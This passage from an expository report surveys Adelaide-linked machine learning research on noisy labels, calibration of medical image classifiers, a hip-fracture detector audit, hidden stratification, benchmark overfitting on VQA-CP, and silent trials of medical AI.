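All these methods look better than they are when label errors are random. Cordeiro and colleagues also tested image-dependent errors, which they made by training a weak classifier on 5% of the correct CIFAR-10 labels and using its predictions to label the rest. Only 32% to 38% of these labels were wrong, yet LongReMix scored between 82.5% and 85.9%, about ten points below its result with half of the labels randomised. It beat DivideMix by less than one point.

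If nearly all labels are wrong, even the low-loss set is badly contaminated. *ScanMix* (Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts without labels. It trains the network to give altered copies of the same image similar features, then uses those features to find each image's nearest neighbours. In the main training, ScanMix pulls together the predictions for neighbours that have the same label, while a DivideMix-style procedure handles the suspect labels. Sachdeva and colleagues note that methods that learn without labels tend to do better than others above 80% random noise but worse below 50%, because images that look alike can belong to different classes. They designed ScanMix to combine the benefits of learning with and without labels, and they report the best results at the time for severe noise on CIFAR and Red Mini-ImageNet.

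### Images that belong to no known class

All of these methods assume that every image belongs to one of the known classes, which is false under open-set noise. If a dataset of dogs and wolves contains a horse, relabelling it as either one would still be wrong. The program should drop the horse but relabel a mislabelled dog, so it has to tell the two kinds of error apart.

Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *EvidentialMix*, do this with a network that measures its own uncertainty. (The paper lists Ian Reid and Carneiro under the University of Adelaide, though both give AIML as an affiliation on LongReMix.) The network's output for each class counts as evidence, with negative outputs set to zero. Adding 1 to the evidence for class c gives α_c, and S is the sum of these numbers over all classes. The loss is

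L = Σ [ (y_c − α_c/S)² + α_c(S − α_c) / (S²(S + 1)) ]

where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first part measures the error and the second the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose a network with ten classes has evidence of 90 for "dog" and none for the other nine. The loss is 0.01 if the label is "dog" and 1.81 if it is "cat". An image with no evidence for any class has a loss of 0.98 whatever its label. Losses therefore cluster at the low end for clean items, at the high end for closed-set errors and in between for open-set errors.

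EvidentialMix fits 20 bell curves to the losses and sorts the curves into three groups by their means, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7. The cut-offs seem to apply to losses rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which would put the image without evidence at about 0.54. A second network then trains as in DivideMix, using only the clean and closed-set items. Its predictions supply better labels for the first network, and the cycle repeats.

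To test EvidentialMix, Sachdeva and colleagues corrupted 30% or 60% of CIFAR-10, with varying proportions of the two kinds of error. They made the open-set errors by swapping in images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and giving them random labels. EvidentialMix had the best accuracy in 17 of 20 settings. With 30% noise, all of it open-set images from CIFAR-100, it scored 92.9% against 89.3% for DivideMix. EvidentialMix was designed to handle open-set noise, but with 60% open-set noise from ImageNet, DivideMix scored higher, at 92.5% against 91.2%.

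The method depends on the network being unsure about unknown images, an assumption that Tian and colleagues rejected for road scenes. The assumption is safer here because randomly labelled images give the network no consistent pattern to learn. Errors from a real search engine are less random. If a search for "wolf" returns hundreds of similar sports logos, the network may learn to classify such logos as wolves with full confidence. Sachdeva and colleagues left these systematic open-set errors to future work.

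### Modelling how labels go wrong

Another approach is to estimate how labels become wrong instead of sorting them into good and bad. *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Noisy-Label Learning via Direction-Agnostic EM Formulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses one network to predict an image's true class and another to predict which label the image will carry, given the image and its true class. If the second network has learned that deer are often labelled "horse", a deer with that label pushes the first network less strongly towards the wrong answer.

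The difficulty is that different explanations fit the same labels. The animal may be a deer with a wrong label or a horse with a right one. Earlier generative methods narrowed the choice by also learning to generate the images, which is slow and works poorly at high resolution. Liu and colleagues replace the image generator with a simple ratio:

p(x | y) ≈ q(y | x) / Σ q(y | xᵢ)

where q(y | x) is the first network's probability for class y, and the sum runs over the images in the current training batch. If three images have deer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their shares are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07.

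They also give each image several candidate labels. One is the original label, another comes from a running average of the network's own predictions, and the rest are random, with more of them when the original label looks doubtful. Two bell curves fitted to the losses measure that doubt, so the old selection method is still used, but it now gives a degree of doubt instead of a yes-or-no decision. A short calculation in the paper shows that two equally weighted candidates that always include the true class have an expected squared error of 0.5, and a single guess does better only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

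The gains are largest for heavy image-dependent noise. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong in this way, accuracy was 90.6%. The best earlier method in the comparison, kMEIDTM, reached 73.8%, and an unprotected network reached 58.9%. At 20% noise, the lead over kMEIDTM was only 0.3 points. On Red Mini-ImageNet with 40% wrong labels, a pair of networks reached 53.4%, compared with 50.7% for LongReMix.

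Accuracy improved much less on Clothing1M, a set of real shop photographs, and had hardly changed after years of work on better methods. Liu and colleagues report 74.4% for a pair of networks, the same as LongReMix and slightly below the 74.8% of DivideMix, which their table for that dataset omits.

Training is much faster, however. On CIFAR-100 it took 2.3 hours, compared with 2.1 for an unprotected network, 7.1 for DivideMix and 30.5 for InstanceGM, an earlier generative method. On Clothing1M it took 8.5 hours, compared with 14 for DivideMix. If 8.5 hours is the time for one network, the two networks that produced the 74.4% result would need about 17 hours, which is longer than DivideMix.

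Users also have to choose between two versions, one for data collected class by class and one for data collected first and labelled afterwards. The version that matched how a dataset was made usually worked better. AG News, a set of news articles, was an exception. Liu and colleagues had put it in the second group, but the class-by-class version worked better. They also warn that rare classes have high losses even when their labels are correct, so the method would need changes for unbalanced data.

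Of the five people on the latest version, revised in December 2025, only Yuanhong Chen still lists AIML as an affiliation. Carneiro is at Surrey, Fengbei Liu at Cornell Tech, Chong Wang at Stanford and Yuyuan Liu at Oxford.

### Calibration and uncertainty in polyp images

Even with better labels, a user still needs to know which individual predictions to trust. Carneiro, Pu and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Deep Learning Uncertainty and Confidence Calibration for the Five-class Polyp Classification*, using images from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Their model sorts growths called polyps into five classes, from harmless to invasive cancer. The class affects treatment because a doctor can remove most precancerous polyps through the colonoscope, but invasive cancer needs surgery. The main dataset has 871 images from 218 patients at a South Australian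 hospital, labelled by laboratory examination of the tissue.

*Machine Learning* (2025) sets out the usual distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance. If glare hides the surface of a polyp, extra training images won't reveal what that picture shows. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from too little knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The polyp model was likely to have considerable epistemic uncertainty, because its dataset contained only 63 images of invasive cancer, from 14 patients.

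Carneiro and colleagues first calibrated the model so that its confidence would match how often it was right. Neural networks are usually overconfident. They corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number s before the softmax step. Logits of (4, 2, 0) normally give the first class a probability of 0.87, but with s = 2 it drops to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too. The program learns s from a separate set of images.

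To estimate uncertainty, the researchers ran each image through the network ten times, randomly switching off some connections in its last layers, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They tried two measures of uncertainty, which worked about equally well. The variance between runs mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ p log p, is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes and reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The system then set aside images with low confidence or high entropy, using thresholds chosen to keep a given share of the images.

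The table compares this calibrated model's accuracy with that of an earlier network from the same group, which set images aside based on raw confidence alone. The Japanese test used 69 images from other colonoscopes, with no retraining.

| Share of images kept | New model, Australia | Earlier network, Australia | New model, Japan | Earlier network, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 59% | 45% | 41% |
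| 90% | 68% | 61% | 48% | 44% |
| 80% | 70% | 64% | 48% | 48% |
| 70% | 73% | 68% | 51% | 49% |
| 50% | 79% | 71% | not tested | not tested |

Setting aside half of the Australian images raised accuracy by 15 points, but the earlier network gained 12 points without calibration or repeated runs. Out of 100 images, the new model would misclassify about 10 of the 50 it kept and set aside about 25 that it would have classified correctly. Average precision, which gives the rare classes equal weight, rose only from 63% to 68%, so much of the improvement probably came from the common classes.

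Calibration did not always help with this sorting. For the ordinary version of DenseNet, the earlier network's successor, accuracy with half of the images kept fell from 69% to 65% after temperature scaling. Carneiro and colleagues found that scaling had lowered the confidence of many correct predictions so far that the system rejected them. Dehghani (2024) describes the same weakness in *Evaluating Confidence Calibration in Endoscopic Diagnosis Models*, noting that the method can lower confidence in the correct class along with everything else. The version of DenseNet with repeated runs did not have this problem. *Detecting, Localising and Classifying Polyps from Colonoscopy Videos using Deep Learning* (2021) builds the same combination of calibration and rejection into a system for whole videos.

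The Japanese results are the most worrying. Some of the drop may be due to the mix of cases, since 17% of the Japanese images showed invasive cancer, compared with 7% of the Australian ones. But even after 30% of the images were rejected, about half of the model's remaining predictions were wrong. Uncertainty estimates that worked well on the new images should have removed far more of the errors. Carneiro and colleagues suggest showing doctors a green flag when confidence is high and uncertainty is low, but they left clinical testing to later work.

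## Reliability in hospitals and other places of use

The polyp model clearly lost accuracy on images from another country. A hip-fracture detector from the same institute seemed to keep its accuracy abroad, but its developers found otherwise when they counted the fractures it would have missed there.

### The hip-fracture detector

In up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture, the first X-ray does not give doctors a diagnosis. Only about a third of the patients they then send for further scans have a fracture. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested a neural network intended to diagnose more of these patients from the first X-ray. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist then at the institute, led the study.

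The images came from ordinary care at the Royal Adelaide Hospital between 2005 and 2015. Of 69,344 hips, the researchers excluded 18,981 (more than a quarter) that contained metal implants, so the detector is no use for such hips. They trained the network on 45,786 hips, 11% of them fractured, and kept another 4,577 from emergency patients for testing. The labels were much more reliable than those in most large datasets because they combined X-ray reports with later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 91% of the patients with fractures in the test set.

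In the main comparison, five radiologists and the network read the same 400 hips, half of them fractured. The network had an AUROC of 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. With an alarm threshold of 0.62, it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, a result no doctor in the study matched.

However, the main analysis counted the radiologists' answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a miss, because it would delay treatment. When the researchers counted it as a fracture, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985, and the network's score fell within the margin of error. The network had a clearer advantage over five doctors from other specialities, who read the images on ordinary ward screens and scored 0.902. In an emergency department, such doctors often start treatment before a radiologist has reported on the X-ray.

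The researchers then ran the network, without retraining, on 81 hips from Stanford University's hospital in California, 40 of them fractured.

| Test | Threshold | AUROC | Fractures caught | Intact hips cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide | 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford, same threshold | 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, new threshold | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

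AUROC barely changed, but the network missed a quarter of the fractures. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two fractures score 0.9 and 0.7 and two intact hips score 0.3 and 0.1. If every score is ten times lower at another hospital, AUROC is still a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.62 misses both fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that the system would be clinically unusable at Stanford with its original threshold.

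A new threshold fixes most of the problem, but a hospital has to collect and label its own fracture images to set it. The Stanford threshold is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers chose it on the same 81 images they used to measure its performance. Even on separate images, catching 39 of 40 fractures would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 87%. Temperature scaling, the correction used in the polyp study, would not have been enough. It divides the logits by a positive number, which never lifts a score from below 0.5 to above it, and the network gave at least one real fracture a score close to 0.0001.

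Finally, the researchers did an algorithmic audit, a systematic search for the ways a model fails. A radiologist examined all ten errors from the 400-hip test and noticed that abnormal bones were common among them. Six of the 400 images showed severe deformities or the effects of Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. The network got half of these six wrong, compared with 2.5% of all images. Six cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the researchers present the result as something to test later.

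The network also missed a badly displaced fracture, the kind that doctors find easy. Its AUROC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, so even a table of results by fracture type would not have shown this error. Subtle fractures are the main reason for wanting such a detector, and they were the only type on which the radiologists did better, with an AUROC of 0.982 compared with the network's 0.964. There were only nine subtle fractures, however.

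The study was a test on stored X-rays, not a deployment. The researchers planned a randomised trial with patients as the next step.

### Failures hidden by a good average

The audit drew on earlier work on what the institute's researchers call *hidden stratification*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several conditions, and a model may do badly on one of them without much effect on its overall score. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and co-authors, including researchers at Stanford, looked for such failures and reported the results in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020).

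One of their examples is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases the network missed had no drain, then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not.

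The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned to recognise the drain as well as the disease. It was therefore less reliable for the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while patients with a drain are already receiving care and are at little risk.

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, which is how the average came to look respectable. If the same negative X-rays are used throughout, the overall AUROC is the average of the subgroup values, weighted by size:

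0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906

(The reported 0.87 is lower, so the three published figures can't all come from one set of X-rays with that mix. The gap between the two groups is large either way.)

A controlled experiment with everyday photographs showed how easily this happens. The researchers trained a network to recognise 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell by 4 points on marine mammals overall and by 14 on dolphins. Giving a quarter of the mountain images random labels lowered accuracy by 5 points on the broad class and by 17 on mountains.

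An OOD detector would not solve this problem, because a pneumothorax without a drain is a familiar kind of image that the model has learned badly, and there may be nothing unusual to flag. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest three approaches. Experts can label the important subgroups before testing, but this is slow and catches only the subgroups they think of. Experts can also study the model's errors after testing, as in the hip audit. Finally, a program can cluster the images by their features and look for a cluster with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On a set of bone X-rays, the clusters did not separate the known subgroups.

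Better training can also help. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues later tested a more comprehensively trained network on pneumothorax. It had an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and stayed accurate in every subgroup they examined. But finding the subgroups remains difficult. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the patient records that developers have.

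### When a robustness test becomes a target

Tests that deliberately differ from the training data are meant to expose failures that ordinary test scores can hide. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that researchers had learned to do well on one such test without making their models more robust. Their paper, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describes this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

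The test, VQA-CP, consists of questions about photographs. Models often answer such questions by guessing from the wording. If most training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", a model can do well without using the picture. VQA-CP is meant to prevent this by grouping questions by their first few words and their answer, then putting whole groups into either the training set or the test set. Common answers in training are therefore rare in the test. This shifts the distribution of answers without introducing new kinds of object.

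But the shift is predictable. If 80% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes" and 20% are "no", a program can invert these frequencies to get weights of 1/80 and 1/20, and so answer "no" 80% of the time. Teney and colleagues built this program, which ignores the picture and everything about the question except its type. They also took an ordinary trained network and discarded its highest-scoring answer each time. A third method penalised a network for giving the right answer when shown the wrong picture. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the last column for questions held out from the training data, where the training data's answer patterns still apply.

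| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-Mixin+H, the best published method overall | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | not reported |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary network | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary network, favourite answer removed | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| Network with wrong-picture penalty | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

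Random guessing scored higher than every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. The wrong-picture penalty gave the best overall score, 55.4 against 52.0 for Learned-Mixin+H, but it lowered the score on familiar questions by more than ten points.

Two common practices had made such tricks hard to spot. VQA-CP had no separate validation set, so many researchers tuned their models on the test set. They also retrained them on a more balanced dataset before checking performance on familiar data. After retraining, the network with the wrong-picture penalty scored less than three points below the ordinary one. The criticism also applies to the authors' own earlier work, including a method that scored best when it used the question openings that define the test.

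Teney and colleagues recommend testing one trained model on both familiar and shifted data, without retraining. For VQA-CP, they would hold out 8,000 training questions and concentrate on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess. They want future benchmarks to cover several types and degrees of shift and to report more than a single overall score. This is good advice for road benchmarks too, since PEBAL's scores on city streets did not indicate its weakness on country roads.

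### Silent trials

Even a good benchmark can't show whether a model will work with a particular hospital's scanners, software and patients. In a *silent trial*, the model runs on current patients' data while the doctors treating them don't see its output. Researchers can compare its predictions with what happened, at little risk to anyone.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it predicted surgery for every kidney. Co-author Melissa McCradden worked at the hospital before becoming AIML's deputy director, so this is not the institute's own research.

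The researchers first suspected a difference in patients, because the new ones were younger than those in the training data and had more obstructions on the right side. Adding age and the side of the obstruction to the model raised AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised AUROC to 0.84 without retraining.

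They then retrained the model with the new data and ran a second silent trial, in which the version that also used the patient's age and the kidney's side had an AUROC of 0.91. It identified 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly ruled out obstruction in 54% of the others. Because only 75 of the 711 kidneys were obstructed, about four in five of those it flagged would not have needed surgery. The model might still spare some infants invasive tests, but a clinical trial would have to show that.

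An OOD detector might not have caught the file-format problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that detectors based on distances between image features find stark outliers but are less reliable at detecting subtle changes in how images are acquired. The researchers caught the failure in the silent trial because they compared the predictions with patients' outcomes.

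McCradden now leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration on silent trials, and is also AI director of the Women's and Children's Health Network in Adelaide. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues argue for testing medical AI locally. A review led by AIML researchers followed in *Nature Health* in February 2026. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found large differences in how hospitals run silent trials, and there were still no formal guidelines. The preprint, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, reports that most studies gave AUROC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the patients' actual condition, which is the check that made the Toronto trial useful.

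CANAIRI has published an argument and a survey of current practice, but the guidelines are still an aim. McCradden hopes that silent trials will become mandatory, which they are not yet. Some other researchers already treat them as a standard step. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* places a silent stage before any use that affects care, and requires stress tests with metal artefacts and unusual anatomy, both of which would cause trouble for the hip-fracture detector.

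Regulators have authorised AI medical devices without waiting for this kind of evidence. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three devices for clinical effectiveness.

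### Vehicles and other machines

Outside hospitals, the institute's main programme on safe use is the Responsible AI Research Centre. One of its themes is "Safe AI in the real world", led by Qi Wu of AIML and Jiajun Liu. Adelaide University says the aim is to develop systems that understand their physical surroundings well enough to move and handle objects safely. It is hard to tell what the centre has achieved so far, because its *Publications* page links to the theme leaders' Google Scholar profiles, which don't separate the centre's work from their other publications. The centre's *News* page, last updated in December 2025, covers its launch, conferences and community outreach.

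The developer of a self-driving car or an aircraft needs a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An OOD detector could contribute by signalling the vehicle to slow down or hand over control when it encounters something unfamiliar. This helps less if the detector and the main system tend to fail on the same objects. Suppose the main system mishandles one unfamiliar object in 100 and the detector misses one in 20. Both fail once in 2,000 encounters if their failures are independent, but once in 200 if the detector misses half of the objects that the main system mishandles. PEBAL and RPL probably share some failures with the main system because they rely on features from the network that classifies the road.

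The published scores for these methods don't show whether they are reliable enough for use, because the scores are calculated from pixels, not from missed obstacles or needless stops. A safety case would also need evidence about mistakes on familiar objects, which an out-of-distribution detector isn't designed to catch.

None of the industry case studies in the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's report on 2023–2025 describes an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in use. The closest is ConstructAI, a prototype that uses a camera on the front of a locomotive to inspect railway infrastructure. Engineers trained it to detect and classify known problems, and the report does not mention any check for unfamiliar ones.
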